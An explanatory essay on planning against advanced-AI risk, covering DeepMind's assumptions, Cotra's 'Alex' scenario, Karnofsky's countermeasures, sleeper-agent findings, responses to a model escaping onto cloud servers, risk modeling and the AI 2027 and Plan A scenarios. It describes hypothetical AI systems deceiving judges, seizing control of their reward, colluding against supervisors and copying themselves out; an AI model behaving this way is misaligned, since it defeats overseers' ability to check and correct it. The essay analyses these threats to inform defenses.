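Shah and colleagues first assume that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. In chess, it went far beyond that level. The best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the human record was 2882. That gap implies the program would score about 98.8% against the strongest player in history. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, so the plan doesn't rely on human overseers alone. One proposal is to have two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers to a human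 judge. Shah and colleagues think such methods could work for systems moderately more capable than their overseers, but perhaps not for superintelligence, which they leave to later work.

Shah and colleagues assume that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though they are highly uncertain about the timing. The company must therefore be able to put its safety measures in place quickly at any time, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into current ways of building AI. They leave out research that might take many years but make AI safer in the end, such as mathematical proofs about how systems behave, though they think others should still invest in it.

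They also consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own development. AI systems that do research could produce better AI systems, which would do research faster still. Whether this feedback keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model to show how. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort going into it, the growth rate of efficiency is

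(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Effort then rises in step with efficiency, so *I* = *cA*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate itself keeps rising. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls even though AI does all the work. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for λ/β in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. The median estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the experiments that researchers need to run, which makes its growth estimates too high. It leaves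 out any increase in computing power too, which makes them too low. Acceleration is therefore plausible, but the evidence is too weak to predict it.

Acceleration would leave people very little time to notice new problems, so the plan has AI take over more of the safety research too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near term. They defer the question of what to do if AI later speeds up capabilities research more.

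The last of the four assumptions in the paper's summary is approximate continuity, which means that capabilities shouldn't make large jumps when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. Progress could still accelerate, because automated research is itself an input. It could be very fast in calendar time and still be smooth relative to the inputs. Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, fairly small and confined to narrow skills.

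If AI progress is continuous, the company can test its safety measures on one generation of AI and correct them before the next. This assumption also justifies much of what the plan omits. Shah and colleagues prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several steps up in scale, and defer other possibilities, such as an AI system that revises its goals as it reasons its way to new concepts.

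The body of the paper adds a fifth assumption, that current methods will remain the main way to build AI. If progress with these methods stalled, much of the planned research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. If developers instead switched to a new approach, the danger would remain, but many of the plans would no longer be suitable.

Other omissions come from the paper's scope. It covers technical defenses against people who misuse AI and against AI that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. It sets aside harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, because each may need its own solution, often involving new institutions. Shah and colleagues consider governance at least as important as the technical work.

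### Finding the assumptions that matter

Specifications like these contain more assumptions than a planner can worry about. RAND researchers developed a method for finding the ones that matter while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The method, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), starts by listing what an existing plan takes for granted. They call an assumption important if the organization would have to change its plans significantly were it false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. Dewar's later book of the same name replaced "important" with the clearer term "load-bearing". A *critical assumption* is load-bearing in this sense, because the plan stops working if the assumption fails.

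A subject can matter a great deal without being a critical assumption. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, and it had spent heavily on preparing to do so. But this wasn't an important assumption, because the plan would have been the same if the Army fought alone. A more important assumption was that its long-range weapons would work, since the plan made little sense without them.

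Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, of which the planners had stated 15. The other eight were implicit, and implicit assumptions are often the most useful to find. One way to look for them is to take each choice in a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to be right. This reveals more when a sensible planner might have chosen otherwise, as with a decision to stress attack over defense. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, since no army would plan to train bad ones. Outsiders can also help. In late 2000, Dewar and others told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning seemed taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the stock market fell before the company had finished doing so.

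To find vulnerable assumptions, Dewar and colleagues asked a group of experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before describing what the Army now did. The exercise kept them from simply extending current trends, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which cast doubt on the Army's assumption that it would keep a leading role in maintaining global stability.

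If the list of assumptions is too long, planners can rank them by importance multiplied by probability of failing. Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list early. The Army had assumed for decades that it would keep large forces in Europe, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would have seemed one of the less plausible ways for that to change.

The same questions help with AI. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, addressed some of them in a checklist of what an AI developer such as Anthropic would need to do as its systems approached and passed human level. He listed assumptions he considered plausible but not certain. Several resemble those of Shah and colleagues, but Bowman also assumed that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more powerful. He pointed out that the checklist, by sorting the work into stages by capability,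 assumes that risk rises with capability fairly predictably. If a less capable system turned out to be very dangerous, the strongest safeguards would come too late.

For the nearcast and DeepMind's plan, the test gives results like these:

| Assumption | What would break if it failed |
|---|---|
| Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months | Any safety measure that takes months to carry out |
| Magma trains its AI with human feedback | Measures that make the feedback more accurate |
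| Current methods remain the main way to build AI | Many of the measures in DeepMind's plan |
| Capabilities grow without large jumps | Using tests on one generation of AI to prepare for the next |
| Economic growth is still below 30% a year | Very little that concerns Magma's safety measures |

Whether an assumption is critical depends on the measure. Better security against theft of Magma's AI would be useful however the company trained it, so assumptions about the training method aren't critical to that measure. This is why Dewar and colleagues recommend the planning method for fairly mature plans. A planner with no measures yet can only guess which assumptions will matter, and has to revisit them once the measures exist.

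### The assumptions in late 2026

Karnofsky's assumption about delay looks the weakest. One of its two possible supports was a comfortable lead, and public test results don't show one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in the fall of 2026, scored 68.9% on a benchmark of finance, coding, legal and tax work, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.1%. On a test of fixing security flaws, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division tied for first place. A gap in scores doesn't translate directly into months of lead, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. Still, a planner would need private evidence to assume that any of these companies could wait a year without losing its lead.

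The other possible support was that competitors might be equally cautious, and there is some sign of this. Hindustan Times reports that shortly before the Argon announcement, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies pledged under a voluntary White House accord to strengthen their internal controls and monitoring. But that pledge doesn't commit them to wait for one another.

Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google said it would release Argon to the public only after finishing tests with US government agencies and a small group of partners. This shows that a leading company can hold back a finished product for safety testing, but it is weak evidence for a delay of 6 to 24 months. Google also planned to give its own teams the model without some of its safeguards. A cautious planner would rework the nearcast with a delay of a few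 weeks and see which measures Magma could still complete.

The nearcast also assumes that nobody can say much about what happens inside an AI system. That was still largely true in 2025, when Shah and colleagues described interpretability, the study of these inner workings, as too immature to detect a misaligned system pretending to be aligned. Bowman hoped interpretability would supply some of the strongest evidence that a system is safe, but thought a convincing case would probably need other evidence too. Digital Trends reported that Google planned to monitor Argon's written reasoning and actions so that it could stop the model when needed. Magma could monitor a model this way without understanding its inner workings, but it shouldn't deploy a system just because the monitor found nothing wrong.

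The evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research is mixed. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarizes Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. Based on a survey of 12 senior staff, the company found no significant overall acceleration of research. An index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30% wasn't statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either no acceleration or a moderate one. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

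Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the *Financial Times* a different explanation for the company's recent progress at the end of November. He said models were improving faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. The October report may have come too early to capture this, because Google has released newer models since then. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, even an inconclusive one.

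METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger effect at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of METR's range, so the two results may not conflict. The companies may also differ in how much their researchers gain from AI.

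AI is speeding up research but is still far from doing it without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks at the company that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. In a harder test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original researchers rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data and hadn't changed course when criticized. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work, but the result fits Karnofsky's assumption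 that AI can't yet fully automate research.

Some measurements now support DeepMind's assumption that progress could accelerate. Approximate continuity is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with one sudden jump at the release of Mythos. thezvi argues that including the company's unreleased models shows progress speeding up more generally instead. A government that tests only released models could therefore be surprised by a jump that the company's staff had seen developing for months.

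## From an assumed path to threats and countermeasures

Once planners have written down a path and its assumptions, they can work out what would go wrong on it. They write the path as a chain of causes and look for the link where harm begins. Then they list the conditions that must hold for events to continue past that link, because a countermeasure works by making one of them false. Finally, they name who must carry out each countermeasure, what powers they need, and the deadline for acting.

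The invented company described earlier has AI systems that write code faster than its staff can read it. Harm begins when a model with unwanted aims alters the training of its successor. This can happen only if the model is able to change the training code and nobody checks the change before training begins. The company could withdraw the model's permission to edit that code, or have someone approve every edit. The head of security might withdraw the permission in an afternoon. Approving every edit would cause delays, and with a rival six months behind, only the chief executive can accept them. Both measures are too late once the successor's training is under way.

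### A company that takes only ordinary care

Cotra's 2022 *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* works through a much longer chain involving a model named Alex and the company Magma, which Karnofsky later borrowed for the nearcast. The analysis rests on three assumptions.

- *Racing forward.* AI companies train the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before those models could defeat all of humanity.
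- *Human feedback scales far.* Magma needs no new training method. A larger model and harder tasks are enough to produce a system that can advance science on its own.
- *Naive safety effort.* Magma works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday use, but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra thought the assumption about training was plausible enough to study closely. She adopted the other two without believing them, because discussions of AI takeover tended to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs. Leaving out that response shows what would happen without special precautions, and therefore what the precautions have to achieve.

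In this scenario, Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on tasks that range from math puzzles to business advice, with scores that depend heavily on human judges.

1. *Alex becomes a capable planner.* Magma wants a system that can solve open-ended problems in science, so it rewards creative, long-range plans.
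2. *Alex comes to understand its own situation.* It reads about machine learning, helps with AI research and receives constant feedback from people. It can therefore learn how Magma trains it and what mistakes its judges make.
3. *Alex plays the "training game".* Judges reward what looks good to them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding the fact that the Earth goes around the Sun, and Magma's judges will have blind spots of their own. The best-scoring strategy is to appear honest and obedient while deceiving the judges whenever that pays.
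4. *Magma puts Alex to work on research.* Hundreds of thousands of copies, or even millions, design better chips, earn money for more hardware and improve their own software, all of which allows more copies to run. Soon people can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising.
5. *Taking control becomes the best strategy.* If Alex still pursues reward, it can guarantee the maximum by seizing whatever process records the reward and defending it. If training has given it some other aim, freedom from human control would probably serve that too.

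The third step is the first to cause harm, but only the kind that employees and advertisers do when they flatter or mislead people. The harm becomes catastrophic at the fourth step, when people can no longer check Alex's work and Alex has become able to resist them. In Cotra's account, Alex is applying what it learned in training to a new setting, not malfunctioning, so a larger model that generalizes better would be more dangerous.

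### Why the obvious fixes fall short

Cotra reviewed precautions that companies already used. Magma could hire more thoughtful judges, but Alex would then gain by exploiting their blind spots. Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers, which works well in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but less well in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument may be wrong. More varied training might leave Alex less sure what kind of test it faced, but would also give it practice in working out how to score well in unfamiliar situations.

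Magma could also stage temptations and penalize Alex for giving in. But some real opportunities would depend on knowledge that no human has, such as a hardware flaw that only Alex has discovered. Alex could be fairly confident that nobody had staged those.

These fixes would probably remove most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a system that deletes a customer's code. They change which behavior scores best, but they don't make honesty score better than playing the training game. If deception still scores higher in even a few situations, a model that watches for them will outscore one that is always honest. Even if Magma eliminates every such situation, the two strategies will only score equally well.

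Penalizing a failed power grab could even backfire. Alex would learn to avoid actions that people might discover in time to punish, but they couldn't punish a successful coup. Magma would see fewer incidents whether Alex had become safer or more patient. In a story Karnofsky wrote about such a failure, one employee cites a chart of falling incidents as proof of safety, and a colleague replies that the systems may just have gotten better at not getting caught.

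The argument is weakest where it moves from cheating to takeover. One reader of Cotra's post asked why a system trained with rewards would value reward at all. Cotra replied that the claim was about behavior, since models with many different motives could end up playing the training game. That reply defends the third step, but the fifth needs more support, because a model might cheat whenever it helps with the task at hand and have no aims beyond that task. Another reader thought training would more easily produce a short-sighted model like this than one that cares about the distant future. But a third pointed out that if Magma goes back and corrects old scores, even a model working on short tasks has a reason to care about who controls the scores later. Cotra wasn't confident that the whole argument was right.

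### Which conclusions depend on the path

Cotra considered the exact story very unlikely and expected a slower transition with many specialized models. Some of the story's conclusions hold anyway. If judges make systematic mistakes, training on their approval rewards a model for exploiting those mistakes, regardless of how many companies lead or how fast progress is. Good behavior in a test is also weak evidence about any system that can recognize the test. Measures against these two problems should therefore transfer well to other development paths.

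The speed of the disaster carries over poorly to other development paths because it requires Magma to release a vast number of copies of a far more capable system into a world that AI has hardly changed. On a more gradual path, models almost as intelligent as Alex would already exist and might help people supervise it, which Cotra named as the most important possible exception. Critics of similar takeover arguments add that during a gradual transition, AI systems with unwanted aims might do better by compromising with people than by fighting them.

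The assumption of naive safety effort also fits the leading companies less well than it once did. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, have a plan that addresses the danger of AI knowingly acting against its developers' intentions. But the assumption holds if even one powerful developer is careless, and when developers compete, the least cautious may release first.

In 2022, Cotra thought experiments could settle little because models then lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. Researchers have since tested parts of the chain, and Bowman's checklist includes two results from Anthropic. Work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, found that human judges sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which supports the third step. In the "sleeper agents" study, researchers trained models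 to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior, and penalizing it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more accurately.

The second result supports the warning about penalties, but the researchers had planted the bad behavior themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training gives a model a lasting goal that a takeover would advance. A planner should therefore treat deception in training as an observed problem and takeover as a serious possibility inferred from it.

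### A measure for each link

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) dropped the assumption of naive safety effort and asked what Magma could do in the 6 to 24 months it has. He thought training Alex to have the right values would be very difficult, because people don't know what they would want if they understood everything Alex does. Magma could aim for narrower properties, such as honest answers to straightforward questions and *corrigibility* (letting people alter the system or shut it down), but even these are hard to distinguish from a good imitation.

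The table attaches some of Karnofsky's measures to the chain and adds who would have to act and when.

| What would have to be true | Measure | Who acts, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Judges miss deception in training | Split work into pieces that people can check, or have AI systems argue opposite sides | Training staff, before tasks become too hard to judge |
| Alex behaves well only while people are in control | Train it on staged opportunities to seize control | Researchers, before release |
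| Nobody discovers that training has failed | Audit work at random and examine Alex's internal workings | A separate testing team, from early in training |
| Alex finds a way out | Fix security flaws, restrict internet access and limit what Alex may do alone | Security staff, before training begins |
| A less careful company releases a similar system | Share safety methods and evidence of danger | Magma's leaders and governments, before Magma's lead runs out |

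In an audit, Magma might take code that had already passed as safe and spend 100 times the normal effort examining it. If this revealed a problem, Karnofsky thought Magma should improve its methods and warn others, because just penalizing Alex would repeat the mistake in Cotra's story.

Another test would give Alex less reason to hide any desire for control. Magma would promise to spend $10 million running a virtual world, then shut down both the world and Alex, whatever happened inside. Alex could therefore seize control of that world without penalty. Even if it wanted control, it might still behave well to help later systems.

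Magma might also learn to read Alex's internal workings. If it penalized the dishonesty it found there, it could end up training Alex to disguise those workings. Magma might do better to use the technique only for testing, since Alex would then not have been trained to defeat it.

Much of the plan relies on AI systems checking one another. An AI system may notice deceptions that people miss, because its abilities are similar to those of the system it is checking. But a person still has to decide which system to believe when one accuses another of lying, and the systems might instead cooperate against their supervisors. Karnofsky judged the overall danger "serious but not inevitable". He thought the outcome depended heavily on how cautious the main companies were, whether capabilities made large jumps, and how well such checks worked.

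### The deployment problem

After all this work, Magma's leaders still won't know for certain that Alex is safe. Karnofsky uses *action risk* for the danger that Magma's own system causes a catastrophe, and *inaction risk* for the danger that someone less careful releases a powerful system while Magma holds back. The *deployment problem* is deciding when to use or release such a system, given this uncertainty and both risks.

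A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the two risks trade off. Let *r* be the chance that Magma's system causes a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that another company's system does so if Magma waits. If Magma's system works, it can find security flaws and help governments detect dangerous AI, which reduces the risk from others to *s*. Releasing it lowers the total risk if

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *s* < *q*

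If *q* is 20% and *s* is 10%, release makes sense when *r* is below about 11%. If Magma estimates *r* at 8%, release appears to reduce the total risk from 20% to about 17%. But if *r* is actually 16%, release raises the total to about 24%. Magma has commercial reasons to prefer the lower estimate, and Karnofsky warned that anyone in this position may be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they act first.

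Magma also has choices besides releasing Alex or doing nothing. Karnofsky's follow-up on deployment introduced an imaginary international agency that monitors AI projects and could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body. Before Magma has a system it can trust, it protects its models from theft, makes agreements with rivals and shares its findings selectively, since a finding about safety may also help a careless company build something more powerful. Once Magma has a trustworthy system, it deploys that system widely for defense and further safety research. If other dangerous releases still seem imminent, the agency can urge governments to stop them, in the extreme case by threatening military force.

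The later measures depend on the assumption that this agency exists. Governments would have to create or recognize it, and come to trust its advice, well before Magma needed its help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky grouped what was needed under alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. Of these, Magma is least able to supply standards and monitoring by itself.

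Karnofsky later argued that there was a real chance of avoiding a takeover even if the research fields concerned with the danger hardly grew. Success would then depend partly on luck, since training might favor honest systems or AI systems might be good at exposing one another. Planners can't arrange for either, but the possibility affects what is worth doing. If disaster can be avoided without a perfect plan, modest measures such as a better audit or a few more months of testing could prevent it.

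### A developer's version

Bowman's 2024 checklist uses similar reasoning to list tasks for a company like Anthropic. Most of the tasks belong to a preparatory stage, before AI can replace people in all jobs that they can do remotely. In the next stage, AI systems do much of the remaining safety research. The checklist has no tasks for the last stage, when AI is broadly superhuman, because Bowman thought it would be too late to recover from major errors and hoped that legitimate public institutions would be making the biggest decisions.

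Some preparations must be finished well before the danger they address. By the time a model requires one level of safeguards, the company should already have strong tests for the next level, because good tests take many attempts to develop. The company also has to prepare its finances and staff for a pause of unknown length, or it may be unable to pause when its own rules require it.

Under Bowman's plan, safety staff make the case that a model is safe, a separate team challenges that case, and the board decides. Ideally the board would defer to respected outside organizations, but Bowman thought these did not exist yet and that Anthropic could do little to create them without a conflict of interest. As a test of the company's safety rules, Bowman proposed that they should still work, or at least fail visibly, if another company adopted them and put someone in charge who thought the dangers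 were mostly nonsense.

One reader objected to the timing of the security measures. Bowman wanted protection against top-priority attacks by the most advanced states only in the second stage, by the time AI was visibly close to rapidly improving itself. The reader thought the company would need it as soon as its systems could speed up AI research more than fivefold, because states would already badly want to steal them. A company that waited until the later deadline could have its systems stolen before the protection was in place.

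### When a model is outside its developer's control

Governments can use the same procedure without predicting how a crisis will begin. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need.

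Detection is difficult because the evidence is likely to be split between the developer and the cloud company. The developer may notice that a model has copied its own files but not know where they went, while the cloud company may see a new customer using a lot of computing power without knowing what the customer is running. A government would need a single office that both could alert at any hour, and would probably have to require them by law to do so.

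It can be just as unclear who should lead the response. An AI safety institute may understand the model best, but such institutes mainly test models and may have no authority in an emergency. A cybersecurity agency has experience with intrusions, though perhaps not with an intruder that can write new software as it goes. The police could investigate a theft, but there may be no human thief. Unless ministers have decided in advance who leads, each body could reasonably wait for another to act.

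Mengesha and colleagues mention powers including access to cloud companies and the ability to order a shutdown. Someone also needs the authority to decide whether to switch off computers that other customers depend on. If a copy is running abroad, the government needs a foreign counterpart with similar powers. A legislature can't create these powers in the hours after an escape, so it has to pass the law before any model can escape.

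Little of this depends on why the model got out. If criminals had stolen it and were running it themselves, the government would still need to find the computers and shut them down. The measures should therefore work well for other paths too, but leaving out one measure could seriously weaken the response. In a small pilot by the same team, some scenarios involving loss of control required 12 of the 13 government capabilities the team rated.

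### Risk models and the EU code

Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have long used formal versions of this procedure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to do the same. They define *risk modeling* as building scenarios that link a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm, then estimating each scenario's likelihood and severity. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward into its possible consequences. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

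Much published work on AI covers only part of this. Developers measure what a model can do, but Touzet and colleagues point out that these measurements are inputs to a risk model, not measures of risk. A high score in hacking doesn't show who would use the model, against what target, or how much damage would follow. A *safety case*, a developer's argument that a system is safe, can't replace a risk model either, because it isn't meant to cover all the ways harm could occur.

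They also warn that published estimates tend to neglect how failures depend on one another. Suppose Magma has three safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that Alex is deceptive enough to defeat all three. For each safeguard still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 5.3% of the time in the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail becomes

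0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

which is about 50 times higher. Cotra's argument suggests exactly this kind of common cause, because a model that can recognize tests of its behavior may pass all of them. Adding another similar test would then help much less than adding a safeguard that works even if Alex is deceptive, such as cutting off its access to the internet.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to build these models, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with limits on how much risk society will accept. Governments would have to set those limits. The risk estimates will be less reliable than in aviation, because engineers know how an aircraft's parts work, while developers can't yet explain much of what happens inside an AI system.

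The European Union adopted part of this approach in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to writing "systemic risk scenarios" for each large-scale risk they identify, and to basing their risk models on those scenarios. Loss of human control is one of the risks they must consider. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The code largely lets companies decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so regulators will have to judge whether a scenario is specific enough to show which safeguard would stop it.

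## Testing a plan by writing out what happens next

A set of measures can look complete and still fail once people act on it. Suppose the two rival companies in the invented example sign their pact on a minimum testing period. The company that is six months behind could then call its next model a minor update, which the pact doesn't cover, and the leader would have no way to check. The pact needs an inspector whom both companies will let in, which the original list of measures didn't include.

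A planner can find such gaps through *scenario scrutiny*, which means trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which people carry out a proposal and it works. The term comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. At each step, the planner asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. People sometimes act against their own interests, through ignorance or a failure to coordinate, but then the planner has to explain why.

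Unlike scenario planning, scenario scrutiny tests a single plan. The AI Futures Project thinks even a one-page story is better than none.

### What a story can expose

Some proposals rest on a bad analogy. For example, a government might plan to retrain people whose jobs AI takes, because earlier waves of automation made societies richer and displaced workers moved into new kinds of work. Suppose AI can do all knowledge work, and office workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want to deal with a person. The writer has to say whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones. Unlike earlier machines, AI may also take the jobs that workers retrain for. But whether retraining helps depends on timing. If capable robots arrive ten years after AI can do office work, an office worker who retrains as an electrician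 could earn a living for those ten years.

Other proposals don't say what should happen after they succeed. Many strategists want the United States to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern asks what it would do next. Suppose it gets there first, and China declares a national emergency and needs a year to catch up. During that year the United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek a United Nations ban on rival systems, license its own system to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth. These choices lead to very different outcomes, so a strategist who can't choose among them doesn't yet know what the United States should try to achieve by winning.

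Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may have no idea who would run the project, and would find this out on trying to write the first scene. Proposals for an international safety agreement are usually more specific, but their writers may forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways out. The AI Futures Project suggests asking "what if" questions to uncover hopeful assumptions like this. What if alignment is much harder than expected, or a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slow enough for China to make all its own chips?

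The project's last example is a law making AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause. The project tests the law against *AI 2027*, its own detailed story of how AI might develop. At one point, the American company OpenBrain is using its Agent-4 system to do research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, DeepCent takes the lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would do little to resolve this dilemma.

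A supporter of liability could reply that the main danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still be there to award damages and developers would take more care. Or the supporter might see liability as one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. For a modest measure like this, it recommends writing a story in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that story is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events. This second test is fairer because a critic who chooses the path can make almost any measure look useless.

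### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story of about 50 pages that moves year by year, then month by month. Its authors extrapolated trends in AI, ran tabletop exercises in which people played the main actors, and took comments from experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, described the writing in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. At each point, the authors wrote down their best guess about what would most likely happen next. Another author, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

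In the story, AI companies automate AI research during 2027, which speeds up progress enough to produce superintelligence within the year. The story then has two endings. In the first, the race between the United States and China continues and people lose control of AI. In the second, OpenBrain slows down in time. The AI Futures Project found the second ending harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The team said it was not recommending what it described.

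The authors disagreed about the dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by publication. The consultant Ryuta Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) that the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The story therefore served as a reference path even for authors who expected events to take several years longer.

According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a strong criticism of *AI 2027* was that it offered no practical way forward. Even its happier ending showed only that success was possible, because it depended on a desperate last-minute change of course.

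### A story about what should happen

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared on July 9, 2026. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project called the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for." In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

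The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages, explains the ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good choices, because the authors decree it. Every other country follows its own interests and will thwart the United States when that pays. Hamamoto gives the main steps:

- *2027–2028.* Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election.
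- *2029.* The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both governments have the owners of large data centers declare their chips, and each admits the other's inspectors. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones.
- *2030.* Training resumes under joint rules. Companies publish almost all their research, which helps firms in other countries catch up.
- *2030–2035.* Companies gradually improve AI until it matches the best human experts in every field, then pause.
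- *2035–2040.* Researchers use these systems to work on alignment, while AI systems of different origins watch one another for signs of trouble.
- *2040.* Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful approach to superintelligence begins.

China needs a reason to agree. Astral Codex Ten explains that its leaders share some American fears about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to detect cheating. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that engineers could limit the bandwidth between chips in ordinary data centers. The chips could still run AI models for customers but would be extremely inefficient for training. New training would take place only in data centers whose operators publish what they do.

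The team also had to ask how long such a deal could last. Alexander points out that the New START arms treaty and its predecessor lasted for decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A cheating government might also hide a small share of its chips, which Alexander puts at 1.5%, but the team calculated that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a dangerous system needs so little hardware that inspectors can't find it. Because of these limits, the plan uses the delay to make progress on alignment rather than simply stopping AI for as long as possible.

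If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster. A hundredfold increase would then make it roughly

3 × 3 ≈ 10 times faster

If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year, it would now take about five weeks. Under the plan, both governments therefore hold switches that can destroy the new data centers. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could easily seize the other's centers, so each would destroy its own first.

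### What changed in the writing

In an early draft, the two governments agreed to pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. The AI Futures Project then realized that a reliable agreement would need verification, and that much of the technology for it did not exist. It then added a crash program earlier in the story, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification." The group says this also changed what it wants governments to do now.

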